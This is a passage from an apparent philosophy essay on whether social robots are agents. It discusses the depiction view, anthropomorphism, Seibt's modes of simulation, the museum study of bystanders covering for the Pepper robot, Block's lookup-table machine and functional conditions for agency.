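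Clark and Fischer respond that absorption in a fiction can also produce real behaviour. Clark, for example, sometimes shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films on television. This shows that feeling can lead to action, but shouting at a television carries no risk, so it does little to explain why a soldier would risk his life for a robot. (The soldier may also want a useful machine back.) The commentators who raised the problem gave a better answer. They suggested that people may separate the machine from the character in thought but fail to do so in feeling, especially when the robot is in the room with them. This answer preserves the depiction view, but it means that what people calmly say about a robot may be a poor guide to how they will treat it.

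### Do people take robots for real agents?

Eng, Yam and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, argue this point much more forcefully. They think robots affect people in the same way as a haunted house. Visitors say before and after the tour that the werewolves are actors, but they scream and run when one comes at them down a dark corridor. Similarly, people give in to social pressure from a robot that misjudges the length of a line, and when a robot supervisor criticises them, they behave more spitefully towards it if it looks more human. Eng and colleagues argue that people would have no reason to retaliate against a depiction.

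The depiction view can accommodate most of this. Clark and Fischer never claimed that people keep reminding themselves that the robot is a machine. A reader absorbed in a novel doesn't start afresh with each sentence, and someone absorbed in a conversation with a robot needn't either. Clark and Fischer also object to several commentators' phrase "mere depiction", because people are gripped by the story depicted, and nobody would call *King Lear* a mere depiction. Visitors to the haunted house run, but they don't report a werewolf to the police, which suggests they know it isn't real.

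Another part of the reply is much less convincing. Clark and Fischer argue that if people see a robot *as* a real social agent, it isn't one. This doesn't follow, since many people who are seen as honest are honest. They also define a genuine social agent as a living being that can interact socially with humans. That rules out every robot from the start, however it works inside, and gives no reason to change her mind to a critic who thinks something could be an agent without being alive. The definition is harmless when the subject is what people imagine, but it can't be used to show that robots lack agency.

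Another worry is that people who don't know how robots work may not see them as depictions. A ventriloquist sits beside the dummy, and a talking doll has a ring in its back for a child to pull, so it is obvious where the voice comes from, but a robot gives no such clue. Many people have learned what they know of robots from films. Some commentators pointed out that participants in Wizard of Oz experiments, where a hidden person controls the robot, often believe it is acting by itself. Studies have also found that people's behavior and brain responses differ depending on whether they think a person is in control. It isn't clear why that belief should matter if everyone always sees a depiction.

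Clark and Fischer accept that a robot's controls are hidden and that some users have no idea who is responsible for what it does. They answer that people also treat Kermit as acting by himself, and improvise their side of the conversation, even though a puppeteer is plainly at work. This shows that people can treat something as autonomous without believing that it is, but not that people who treat a robot as autonomous lack that belief. Someone who has never wondered how the robot works may not be pretending at all. Young children are an obvious example, since Clark and Fischer report that children don't separate fictional worlds as adults do until they are seven or older. Some people with dementia may be another.

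Newer robots that use a language model to choose their words raise a related problem. A depiction normally has someone behind it who decided what it should represent, and Clark and Fischer think that people hold whoever made that decision responsible for the robot, as when the owner of a dented car seeks damages from a robot's operator. But nobody decides on the particular remarks that a language model generates. The depiction view can probably accommodate this, because the actress who plays Snow White at Disneyland also improvises, and Disney is responsible for the role without having written every line. However, this reply compares the robot to an actress, who is an agent herself, rather than to a puppet.

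### Is anthropomorphism enough?

Petersen and Almor (2023), in *Anthropomorphism, not depiction, explains interaction with social robots*, think the idea of depiction is unnecessary for understanding how people treat robots. Drivers beg and scold a car that won't start, though the car doesn't depict anybody. If ordinary anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that aren't human, explains this, it can explain how people behave with robots too, without a special mental process for depictions.

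Clark and Fischer reply that scolding a car isn't a social interaction, because the car just sits there, whereas a robot concierge responds to what people say. When a woman told one in a shop that she needed to powder her nose, it asked her to rephrase the question. She then asked where the bathroom was, and it sent her to aisle 13. Clark and Fischer are right that anthropomorphism alone doesn't explain how the woman and the robot managed to respond to each other, but depiction doesn't explain it either. A customer can get directions from a machine without imagining anybody, and the people who typed their questions to the robot receptionist without saying hello seem to have done so.

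Their other reply is better. Anthropomorphism is one-sided: a driver can give his car any personality he likes. Someone interpreting a depiction has to consider what somebody meant it to represent, so a visitor to Florence isn't free to decide that David is an apple picker. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, have useful terms for the two sides: "anthropomorphism" is what users do when they perceive human qualities in a robot, and "anthropomimesis" is what developers do when they design such qualities in.

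A successful depiction needs both a designer's intention and an observer's interpretation, but either can occur without the other. Lewis and colleagues imagine someone who sees a robot calibrating and takes the movement for an apathetic shrug. Nobody designed a shrug, so the observer is anthropomorphising, as a driver might with a car. A robot's greeting is different because its designers meant it as a greeting and its owner can tell. Petersen and Almor's appeal to anthropomorphism therefore seems right for the shrug, and Clark and Fischer's appeal to depiction seems right for the greeting. Some robot actions may fit neither account, if Seibt (2023) is right in *Depiction as possible phase in the dynamics of sociomorphing* that robots actually perform some simple social actions instead of depicting them.

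### What people say they believe

It is difficult to find out what people think robots are by asking them. In a study that Clark and Fischer discuss, 90 children and teenagers aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot, and then answered questions about it. Sixty per cent said that Robovie had feelings, and 89 per cent said that a person could sell it. Asked whether it was a living being, 14 per cent said yes, 48 per cent said no and 38 per cent wouldn't commit to either answer. Clark and Fischer's explanation is that "Robovie" can refer either to the machine, which can be sold, or to the character, which has feelings. But some participants may simply have believed that people can sell things that have feelings, as they do with puppies.

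Datteri's stances help to sort out such answers. If a friend asks the companion robot's owner what she really means by "it's tired", her reply might express any of these:

- **Realism:** "It really is tired, the way I get tired."
- **Non-realism:** "I can't say I believe it's tired." This covers every position that stops short of realism, including the four below.
- **Eliminativism:** "No, it isn't tired. Robots don't get tired."
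- **Reductionism:** "All I mean is that the battery is nearly flat."
- **Fictionalism:** "It's tired in the story we have about it, where it's had a long day."
- **Agnosticism:** "I have no view on whether it can be tired."

A person can hold some of these positions together. Most fictionalists about the robot's tiredness are probably also eliminativists about it, just as people who say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street don't believe he exists. A person can also take different positions on different states. The owner might be a realist about whether the robot knows where its charger is but an eliminativist about whether it feels tired, and so grant it some intentional agency but no feeling.

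Datteri counts Clark and Fischer's proposal as a form of fictionalism. If Clark and Fischer are right, we should expect most people who play along with a robot to be fictionalists about it, and few to be realists.

In the pilot study *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (2026), Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, including Datteri, asked 66 people in Swedish about robots' "thoughts and intentions". They avoided the word "mind" because it can also refer to feelings. Participants chose between three statements: that today's robots have thoughts and intentions, that they lack genuine ones, and that the participant doesn't know. They then made the same choice about robots in principle, including future ones. Next, they rated 15 claims intended to make them reflect, such as "Insects can think" and "Thinking requires a nervous system", and answered the question about robots in principle again.

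Forty-seven of the 66 respondents said that today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, 16 didn't know, and only three said that robots have them. Respondents were more open to the idea that robots could have thoughts and intentions in principle. Thirty-four denied this, 20 didn't know, and 12 thought they could. The fall in denials and the rise in acceptance were both statistically significant, but those 12 were less confident than the others, with a median confidence of 2.5 out of 5 against 4. Many who denied that robots think said that robots are programmed, or that they lack biology or consciousness. Those who said that today's robots have thoughts and intentions tended to say that it depends what you mean by thinking.

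Reflection changed very little, with 60 of the 66 people giving the same answer about robots in principle before and after it. Thellman and colleagues take this as a hint that the answers express beliefs, which people don't readily revise, rather than assumptions adopted for convenience. But the reflection was brief, and people may repeat an answer because they gave it a few minutes earlier.

With only three realists out of 66, the study gives little support to the idea that people sincerely think today's robots have minds. It doesn't refute Eng and colleagues, because their claim was about people interacting with a robot, whereas these participants filled in a questionnaire with no robot present. About two-thirds of them had little or no experience of robots and AI. They were also a convenience sample with a median age of 27, so the percentages may not hold for other people.

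The study also can't confirm that people are fictionalists, because it didn't offer fictionalism as an answer. Someone who happily treats a robot as a character would probably have chosen "lack genuine thoughts and intentions", and so would someone who finds the performance silly. The 16 who didn't know are a bigger problem for Clark and Fischer, because people watching *Hamlet* don't doubt that the actor playing Polonius is alive. Clark and Fischer are confident that people who credit gadgets with "a mind of their own" are speaking metaphorically and would say no if asked whether the gadget literally had one, but about a quarter of this sample wouldn't say no about robots.

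### When the thing that depicts is itself an agent

Even if Clark and Fischer are right that nearly everyone sees social robots as depictions, it doesn't follow that the robots aren't agents. When Laurence Olivier played Hamlet, he was a depiction of a Danish prince and also a man with beliefs and plans of his own. A depiction is not the thing it depicts, so Olivier wasn't Hamlet, but he was still an agent.

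Clark and Fischer distinguish depictions that use actors from those that use props, and they class robots as props, along with dolls and ventriloquists' dummies. This is surely correct for a robot that plays a stored clip, and largely correct for Disney's Olaf, since a hidden puppeteer chooses his gestures. But the neck controller lowers Olaf's head when his neck motor gets hot, without any instruction from the puppeteer. The controller is arguably a minimal agent, and it isn't part of the snowman's character.

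The wheeled robot that finds its way to a charging dock is a clearer case. Clark and Fischer assign Dennett's intentional stance to the character and his design stance to the physical robot. That works for a puppet, whose character may want things even though the cloth wants nothing. But we can predict where the wheeled robot itself will go, including which way round the table, by assuming that it wants to charge, and we could do so even if the designers had given it no face or character. Dennett would say that the machine has the goal. Someone who disagrees needs an argument about the machine beyond the fact that it also plays a character.

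If some robots are more like actors than puppets, the character may be a bad guide to the agent underneath, just as an actor playing a drunk is usually sober. A robot could portray a sleepy, contented pet while its software planned how to reach the charger before the battery died. An owner who thought only about the pet would miss the one goal the machine really had. The machine might also pursue its goals without feeling anything, unlike an actor playing a grieving father, who, being a person, feels something on stage, even if only nerves.

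## The view that interaction can make a robot's social agency real

Some philosophers think many social abilities are like a handshake, which takes place between two people and can't be found by examining either one alone. On this view, anyone who asks only what is inside a robot will miss abilities that it has in its dealings with people. When a person and a delivery robot meet in a narrow corridor and each moves aside for the other, they have coordinated their movements, whatever else is true of the robot. Clark and Fischer's account of robots as depictions explains little about this case, since the robot isn't portraying a character when it moves aside.

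Defenders of this view make very different claims about what interaction makes real, and some are much easier to support than others.

### Why encounters with robots are not simply make-believe

The philosopher Johanna Seibt, in a chapter of Hakli and Seibt's *Sociality and Normativity for Robots* (2017), argues against treating people's encounters with robots as fiction. She first distinguishes two kinds of pretending. In the first, only the person plays a part, as when a child rides a stick as a horse or a driver greets his car. In the second, fictional interaction, both sides play a part, as when someone bows to a king in a play and the king waves her forward. An exchange of greetings with a NAO robot seems to be of the second kind. Roboticists often describe such encounters this way too. Cynthia Breazeal, who built the expressive robot head Kismet, wrote of people interacting with a sociable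 robot as if it were a person.

Seibt thinks this makes no sense, because calling something a person not only describes it but also commits the speaker to treating it in certain ways, and nobody can make half a commitment. Someone who says "it's as if I hereby promised you" has promised nothing. When Romeo promises to come back to Juliet, the actor commits himself only to playing Romeo. Ordinary social acts are also hard to pretend, because they depend on outward behaviour and not on private intentions. A man who says good morning to his neighbour has greeted her, even if he secretly meant only to act out a greeting.

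In reply to Clark and Fischer, Seibt points out that a rescue robot can give orders as somebody's representative, but not as a fictional character such as Hamlet. People in a smoke-filled corridor would have no reason to obey an order to turn left if the order existed only in a story.

This is a good argument against the idea that everything between people and robots is make-believe, but it doesn't show that the robot itself does anything social. The fire service can also use a recorded announcement to order people out of a building, and the order still comes from the fire service. Seibt concludes that "as if" is too vague and that we should instead say how closely a robot's action resembles a person's, though she doesn't claim that robots are persons.

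### Simulating a greeting

By simulation, Seibt means a similarity between two processes. An agent fully realises an action if it carries out all the processes that make the action up. Short of that, she distinguishes five modes of partial realisation. Her definitions are formal comparisons between systems of processes, but informally the modes run from the closest match to the loosest roughly like this:

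1. Replicating: everything that does some work in the human action has a counterpart in the robot that does the same work, perhaps in a different material.
2. Imitating: the robot goes through similar steps, but some of them do their work only in part.
3. Mimicking: the robot reproduces the outward course of the action without most of what normally lies behind it.
4. Displaying: the robot produces a recognisable sign of the action, such as upturned corners of the mouth for a smile.
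5. Approximating: the robot's behaviour resembles the action in a few respects.

In the recorded lecture *How social should AI be?* (Bielefeld University, 2024), Seibt applies the scheme to a greeting in which people recognise each other, nod, smile, raise their eyebrows and say hello. For illustration, she supposes that Kismet recognises people poorly and has a crude smile but a good voice, while Sophia, a humanoid with a lifelike face, recognises people better but has a worse voice. Both robots greet people, but they are good at different parts of the greeting.

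The companion robot's greeting might come out like this:

| Part of the greeting | What the robot does | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Facing each other | Turns its head towards her and follows her as she moves | Fully realises |
| Recognising her | Matches her face to a stored one, but would also accept a photograph | Imitates |
| Nodding | Lifts its head at the right moment | Mimics |
| Saying hello | Plays a chirp | Displays |
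| Meaning it as a welcome | Chirps only when someone arrives | Approximates, at best |

People could dispute any of these verdicts, but the scheme gives them a definite question to argue about, such as whether matching a face is enough for recognition, instead of whether the robot "really" greets her. It also allows for many kinds of greeting, since five parts with six options each, including full realisation, give 6⁵, or 7,776, combinations on the robot's side alone.

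Seibt ranks social coordination on ten levels. The lower levels include automatic adjustments, such as people in a lift spreading out when someone else gets in. The top level is teamwork in which people feel that "we" are doing something together. She thinks robots fully realise some of the lower levels, such as keeping a suitable distance, and only simulate the higher ones, such as coordination based on empathy or an understanding of norms.

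This lets Seibt accept part of the depiction view. When Asimo makes a ceremonial bow, people see a depiction of a bow, but when it points to the right, she thinks they see a genuine act of pointing. The claim about pointing needs more support, because an arrow on a wall also gets people to look right. There would be a stronger case for calling Asimo's pointing genuine if it pointed again after noticing that a visitor had looked left.

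Seibt also cites evidence that robots' movements trigger many of the same preconscious mechanisms in observers as human movements do. This counts against the claim that people experience robots only as depictions, but it is poor evidence that the robot has a social ability, since Heider and Simmel's cardboard triangles also looked social to nearly everyone. Support for her claim about the robot comes instead from its actual adjustment to the person, which is evidence of minimal agency.

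### Seeing what a robot can really do

Seibt and her colleagues call the perception of real but non-human social capacities "sociomorphing", as distinct from anthropomorphism, in which people only imagine the capacities. Zebrowski and McGraw (2022), in *Carving Up Participation*, quote the Seibt group's example of a person who undresses in front of a dog without shame. She treats the dog from the start as a different kind of company, rather than taking it for a human being and then reminding herself that it isn't one.

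An owner could treat a robot in the same way. If she steps into its path because she expects it to stop, and it does, she has correctly perceived something it can do. But she may well be anthropomorphising if she hurries home because she thinks it misses her.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people judge machines by standards specific to machines. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) found that people see an AI system as behaving badly when it is disagreeable and performs poorly. We might think the same of a human assistant, but we would also expect a human to have faults. One tentative interpretation is that people expect AI to have some social capacity that nobody has yet named, and take its absence for bad behaviour. However, they may simply expect products to work.

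The main difficulty with the term "sociomorphing" is that it implies the perceived capacity is real, since nobody can perceive a capacity that isn't there. We have to know what the robot can do before we can tell whether the owner is sociomorphing or anthropomorphising, so the term can't help us find out what the robot can do. The two might also feel the same to her.

Seibt's lecture does allow for mistakes of this kind. Some cat owners think their cat sees them only as a source of food and warmth, while others think it loves them. Seibt calls the corresponding mistake about robots, taking a loose simulation for a close one, sentimentalism. The remedy could be to change the robot or its owner's beliefs about it, and Axelsson and Shevlin complain that loose talk of human-likeness makes it hard to tell which to change.

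### Emotion between people

Seibt's examples mostly concern movement. Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano, who wrote *Living with Robots*, apply a similar idea to emotion. In an interview, Huby and Ervas's *Conversation with Paul Dumouchel* (2025), Dumouchel describes emotion as a continuous, public process in which people adjust to each other, and which they only later divide into named states such as anger. He rejects the common view that anger is a private state that may or may not show on someone's face. On that view, a robot with an angry face and no such state would be faking.

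His example is two people getting to know each other. Whether each likes the other depends partly on whether the other likes them. Their attitudes form as they respond to each other, so neither has a settled attitude for the other to discover. One may still end up liking the other without being liked back.

On this account, a robot's sad face can be part of an exchange in which the person's response is real, rather than a false report about the robot's insides. But Dumouchel says plainly that robots don't have emotions. Engineers can program a robot to react to emotional cues, but he thinks full emotional coordination is far more complex. Robots can also simulate empathy without experiencing it. He and Damiano use "artificial empathy" to mean a way of studying how people relate to robots and what ethical problems arise, not a trait of the robot.

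If emotions aren't private states, it's odd to deny them to robots on the ground that robots experience nothing. Dumouchel would do better to say that today's robots coordinate too poorly to have emotions, though then a better robot might have them. I also expect most people to resist the idea that emotion is wholly public, because someone can lie awake furious about an email with nobody there to respond.

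Dumouchel is more helpful on Paro, a robot baby seal for people in care homes and hospitals, which he says "has no world". A person and a dog can take an interest in the same thing, such as a passing fly or a thrown stick, but Paro only responds to whoever is holding it. Dumouchel thinks robots should have objectives they can pursue with people. By this standard, the wheeled robot that leads its owner to an unplugged charging dock is a better social partner than a cuddlier robot that only purrs.

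### Responsibility and social agency

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh extends the emphasis on interaction to moral responsibility. Philosophers usually hold that a moral agent must choose freely, know right from wrong and be conscious. Like Danaher, Coeckelbergh objects that we can't check whether even other people meet these conditions. A court can't look into a defendant's mind, so it imagines the events as well as it can and judges by how the defendant appears.

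He therefore proposes "virtual" agency and responsibility, which we ascribe to humans or robots because of how they appear to us when we interact with them. If a robot appeared to have the capacities of a moral agent, we should hold it virtually responsible for what it did, whether or not it really had them. We should then respond with virtual blame, which requires only that the robot appear unhappy about it. Coeckelbergh didn't think that any robot of the time appeared to be a moral agent, so he wanted people to blame designers and users until one did. He takes the appearance and the human practice that relies on it to be real, but leaves open what goes on inside the robot.

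I think the comparison with courts supports the opposite conclusion. A court treats appearances as evidence. If it learns that a defendant was sleepwalking, it revises its judgment of his responsibility, even if he looked wide awake to every witness. Coeckelbergh allows that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others, but it's hard to see what makes them more adequate if the facts about the defendant's mind don't matter. His proposal could also give companies a reason to build robots that look sorry.

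Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, trust appearances much less. They expect companies to make products that deceive people in ways that are hard to detect, and think common sense is too crude to judge which machines are agents. But they believe some AI systems really are social agents, meaning that the systems respond to social norms and institutions, and act autonomously in ways that affect how people deal with one another. They don't think this kind of agency requires consciousness or moral agency.

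They argue against setting a single threshold for agency, because a machine can have a lot of it in one setting and hardly any in another. Anti-lock brakes adjust faster than any driver consciously could, but they do nothing else. A self-driving car might manage well on a motorway and still have little or no social agency. It might, for example, lack the social skill of knowing when to edge onto the pavement. Pedestrians in Lisbon may expect a car to do this when an ambulance has to get through a narrow street, but the same move might alarm people in San Francisco.

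This position attributes more to the machine itself than the others do, and I think it is right that agency comes in degrees. But "responding to norms" can mean very different things. In a chapter that Hakli and Seibt summarise, Johannes Brandl and Frank Esken describe three stages. At the first, an animal may conform to a rule because stronger members of its group enforce it. At the second, a young child follows a rule because others expect it. At the third, someone with a full understanding follows the rule because it applies to every case of that kind. A companion robot that goes quiet at ten every night because of a timer hasn't reached even the first stage. If it learned to go quiet whenever someone was asleep, including guests, it would respond to more of what the rule is for, though it might still not understand that noise can be inconsiderate.

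### People who cover for the robot

In *Playing the Robot's Advocate*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) examined how much of a robot's social skill comes from the people around it. They recorded visitors to a Paris science museum talking to an autonomous Pepper robot, with 100 encounters in the museum's hall and 100 in a laboratory open to the public. They studied moments when the conversation went wrong and a bystander explained what the robot was doing.

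In one encounter, a man asks Pepper for a joke and it doesn't answer. Two people behind him explain that it hasn't finished its dance and that he is disturbing it. Pepper then tells him to say "stop dancing" if he wants it to stop. He does, and it replies that it can't, because it isn't dancing. Everyone laughs, and one of the bystanders says that the robot is trolling him. They treat what could have been a plain contradiction as Pepper's joke at the man's expense.

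In the second encounter, Pepper has just explained where its name comes from when a young girl laughs and jumps towards it. Pepper says "pardon?", which its software produces when it detects sound but recognizes no words. The girl protests that she didn't say anything. The adults with her then turn this speech recognition failure into a lesson in manners. They tell her that Pepper has introduced itself and that she should do the same, so she tells it her name.

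Rudaz and Licoppe conclude that we shouldn't call a robot social before anyone has interacted with it, because people's efforts are part of what makes it social. They selected these cases because bystanders stepped in, so we can't tell from their study how often this happens, and people may be less generous to a robot they have owned for a year. But the cases do show how a robot can seem to understand a situation when other people have supplied the understanding. The bystanders also referred to Pepper as "he" or "it" while leaving it out of the discussion, which isn't how people usually treat a full participant.

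The joke and the introduction really happened between the participants, as we would expect if interaction makes a robot's agency real. But Pepper contributed very little to either, which is a difficulty for that view.

Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, suggests how a robot might contribute more. Jung thinks roboticists rely too heavily on theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict what others do by working out their beliefs, desires and intentions. They tend to assume that meaning begins in a hidden mental state and is then expressed in behaviour, that understanding someone means inferring this state, and that an observer can do this just by watching.

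Jung instead proposes that people settle what an action means by responding to it. Raising a hand and moving it from side to side could be a greeting, but nobody can be sure until they see how the other person takes it. A robot should therefore treat each action partly as a test, and try to put things right if people don't respond as expected. If Pepper had worked like this, it might have noticed the girl's protest and explained that it hadn't heard her properly, instead of leaving the adults to make sense of its "pardon?"

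This is sensible advice for designers, and Jung doesn't want them to abandon theory of mind. It is less convincing as an account of what actions mean. If a man waves for a taxi and a stranger waves back, he hasn't greeted the stranger, and he can say so. Jung could answer that the man's correction is another move in the interaction, but people accept it because they assume he knows what he was trying to do. Jung also cites language models as systems that respond sensibly without inferring mental states, since they only predict a plausible continuation. But they may represent people's beliefs in order to make that prediction.

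### When only one side understands

Critics can use the museum recordings to argue that, in general, if the human supplies all the understanding, there is no social interaction, only a person interpreting a machine. Zebrowski and McGraw, who are sympathetic to the view that interaction matters, concede that meaning-making between people and current robots is largely one-sided.

Their reply draws on participatory sense-making, the theory that some understanding arises in an interaction and can't be reduced to what each participant intends. Its standard example is two people who try to pass in a hallway and keep stepping to the same side. Neither intends this, and it takes both of them to keep it going. Social interaction also doesn't require equal partners. Zebrowski's dog steals things to start a chase, and runs more the angrier Zebrowski gets. The dog understands much less than Zebrowski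 does, but the two are still playing together.

Zebrowski and McGraw also describe an experiment that suggests how to tell a real contribution from an imagined one. Two people, who could neither see nor hear each other, moved along a line on a computer and felt a signal whenever they crossed a fixed object, the other person, or a lure that copied the other person's movements at a distance. They had to click when they thought they had met the other person. When the two people crossed, both felt the signal and turned back, so they kept meeting. The lure moved like a person but didn't turn back in response to anyone, and participants found each other more often than not.

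The same test works for robots, at least in principle. If the owner changes what she does, the robot's behaviour should change in a way that affects what she does next. A stored greeting fails, because it plays to the end even if she has walked out. The wheeled robot passes when it chirps, waits for her to follow, and comes back for her if she goes the wrong way. So the objection is wrong if it means that the robot can't contribute anything.

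It is right about understanding, though, because the robot might respond to her at every step without grasping that she is helping it. The dog is a more persuasive partner because it wants the chase, and the theorist Mark Bickhard argues that today's robots have no such stake in the world. Responsiveness of this kind therefore establishes at most minimal agency in a social setting, not intentional agency.

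Whether the robot feels anything is a separate question. On this view, its participation is real because it takes turns, adjusts and corrects misunderstandings, and it could do all of this whether or not it had any experiences. A shop assistant, too, can greet the hundredth customer of the day without feeling any pleasure. Seibt and her colleagues do study the sense of being with another that people have around robots, which they call experienced sociality. When the owner says that her kitchen feels less lonely in the evenings, she is reporting her own experience of this kind, not the robot's.

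## The view that the cause of the behaviour decides

Suppose two wheeled companion robots behave identically, including fetching their owner when someone has unplugged the charging dock. The first robot works out what to do from a map of the flat and a record of what has brought her over before. A person in another building steers the second. If the operator makes no mistakes, the owner can predict both robots equally well, and both respond to her at every step. Yet many people would say only the first could be an agent, because the second does nothing by itself.

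On this view, whether a robot is an agent depends on what produces its behaviour, so Dennett's standard of reliable prediction is not enough. Supporters can agree that we usually recognise agents by their behaviour, but they think even perfect behaviour can mislead us. They disagree about which causes matter. Some think the control system must be organised in the right way, whatever hardware it runs on. Others think an agent needs a living body, or at least one that maintains itself.

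### Block's lookup machine

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that converses as well as a person but has no intelligence at all. By intelligence he means the possession of thought or reason, which even a dull person has. His target is the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. (The word "capacity" matters, because a paralysed person, or one who chooses to play dumb, still has it.)

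The machine takes part in typed conversations of up to an hour, and it works like this:

1. English has a finite number of words, and nobody can type more than so many of them in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. An enormous team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
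3. The programmers store these conversations in the machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
4. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

The machine can answer anything, including questions nobody has asked before. But it only searches a list, and Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

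The same trick would work for a robot. If its camera takes black-and-white pictures with a fixed number of dots, it can receive only a finite number of picture sequences in a day, so programmers could in principle store a movement for each one. Such a robot could greet its owner, comfort her and droop at bedtime, always at the right moment, without having any thoughts of its own.

### Why it doesn't matter that nobody could build it

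Block also describes a more economical version, in which conversations that begin alike share their openings. The machine stores one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. If the judge can choose among b remarks every time, then a conversation with n remarks from the judge requires

b + b² + b³ + … + bⁿ

stored replies, because any of b new remarks can follow each reply. The numbers below compare a toy case, in which the judge has only ten possible remarks, with Block's admittedly arbitrary guess that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words.

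| Remarks from the judge | Stored replies, 10 possible remarks | Stored replies, 10¹⁵ possible remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 110 | about 10³⁰ |
| 3 | 1,110 | about 10⁴⁵ |
| 6 | 1,111,110 | about 10⁹⁰ |
| 50 | about 10⁵⁰ | about 10⁷⁵⁰ |

Block allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation, so about 50 come from the judge. By the judge's sixth remark, the machine would need more replies than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰). The original version lists whole conversations and would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ of them.

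Nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine, at least in a universe like ours. Block replies that this doesn't matter if the behaviourist defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, because one conceivable case of that capacity without intelligence refutes the definition. The behaviourist could claim instead that the two are linked by a law of human psychology. The machine may break physical laws about how much information fits into a given space, but Block sees no psychological law that it breaks. He also suspects that a much smaller table would do if the machine only had to match ordinary people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble.

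Dennett responded to an early version of the paper by proposing an amendment, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without needing resources that explode in this way. This rules out the lookup machine, but Block points out that it does so by adding a condition on what happens inside, which is what he was arguing for. Block seems right, even though the condition is weak.

The size of the table does support a more modest behaviourist claim, that good behaviour can be excellent evidence of thought without being the same thing as thought. If no lookup machine in our universe could keep up a varied conversation for an hour, then a robot that manages it must be doing something other than looking up its replies.

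### Borrowed intelligence

Block holds that if engineers build a machine, such as a robot, that can learn and solve problems, its solutions are its own and not the engineers', just as our thoughts are our own although our parents did a great deal to produce them. The lookup machine, by contrast, never solves anything. Block compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but is only copying each grandmaster's moves against the other.

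Block's objection is that the machine lacks sufficiently rich information processing, whether or not it borrows its intelligence from programmers. He adds in a footnote that it would be just as stupid if its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident. He admits that he can't say much about what this richness is, but the processing needn't resemble ours. If Martians wrote good papers and enjoyed our films, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked on different principles.

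In *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) agrees with Block that the machine has no intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this rather than its inner processes. Ben-Yami compares the machine to a man who recites love poetry while someone whispers the lines to him. But a woman who heard only the poetry couldn't tell that he was repeating it. The comparison therefore seems to work only if behaviour includes where the words come from, and in that case little disagreement with Block remains.

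Block's argument is about thought, so it bears on intentional agency. It doesn't show whether a machine that did think for itself would feel anything.

### Functional conditions for agency

Block rules out only one kind of mechanism. Functionalists go further and define a mental state as whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, a robot wants to charge if it is in a state that a low battery tends to cause and that makes it look for ways to charge. Functionalists can agree with Block about the lookup machine, because it has no states that play such roles.

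Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, define what they call functional agency by three abilities. The system uses information from its surroundings to act towards some objective, it represents how its actions relate to outcomes, and it adapts when that relationship changes. For a social robot, a similar set of conditions might be:

1. It represents a goal. Some internal state stands for the result the robot is after, and that state helps to cause its movements.
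2. It learns from outcomes. What happened the last time affects what it does the next time.
3. It changes its means when something blocks them.

Suppose the owner wedges a cushion under the companion robot's chin just before its evening droop. If the droop is a fixed animation, the neck motor pushes against the cushion until the animation ends. If a hidden operator is lowering the head, the operator notices the cushion and turns the head aside before lowering it. A controller that has learned to save power might do the same, or might leave the head where it is and switch off something else.

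| | Represents a goal | Learns from outcomes | Changes its means when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed animation | No, only a list of motor positions | No | No |
| Teleoperated robot | The operator does | The operator does | The operator does |
| Controller that engineers trained and then froze | Perhaps | Only during training | As far as its training prepared it |
| Controller that goes on learning | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, sometimes in ways that nobody planned |

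The teleoperated robot fails because everything on the list is going on in the operator instead. Block makes a similar point about a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers as long as a sensible person is at the other end, though the capacity to answer belongs to that person. This view reaches the verdict even when the operator makes no mistakes, which was hard to do from behaviour alone. It also allows for mixed cases. If the operator tells the robot to go to the kitchen and the robot finds its own way, the goal is the operator's but the robot is responsible for how it gets there.

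Learned controllers are harder to judge. Disney's Olaf robot lowers its head when a neck motor heats up. The network that controls this behaviour no longer learns, and it may contain a state that represents a cool motor, or only many well-tuned reactions. By contrast, Miehling and colleagues describe robotic grippers that update how they grasp after each success or failure and can partly compensate for a finger that has stopped responding properly.

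An engineer could test whether the wheeled robot represents a goal by opening its map, moving the symbol for the dock to the bedroom and seeing where the robot goes. If it takes a sensible route to the bedroom, going round a chair on the way, the symbol is guiding its behaviour as a goal should. The test is much harder to run on a trained network because its parts are not labelled.

Miehling and colleagues deny that a thermostat has functional agency because it has only the first of their three abilities, and that in a crude form, although Dennett was willing to credit it with a few beliefs. They also hold that functional agency comes in degrees and that it is autonomy in choosing means, not ends. The wheeled robot, for example, decides how to reach the dock but did not choose charging as its goal.

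A robot that met all three conditions in many different situations would have a good claim to intentional agency, because its goal would work like a desire and its knowledge of outcomes like a belief. None of the conditions concerns whether the robot feels anything.

### An information-processing hierarchy

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for something easier to measure than goals. They ask how a system transforms its input, and whether that transformation changes over time. This gives three classes:

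- Class I systems only react. The output is R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t), where I is the input, α is a factor that scales it and ε is random noise. The factor may drift, but the input has no effect on it.
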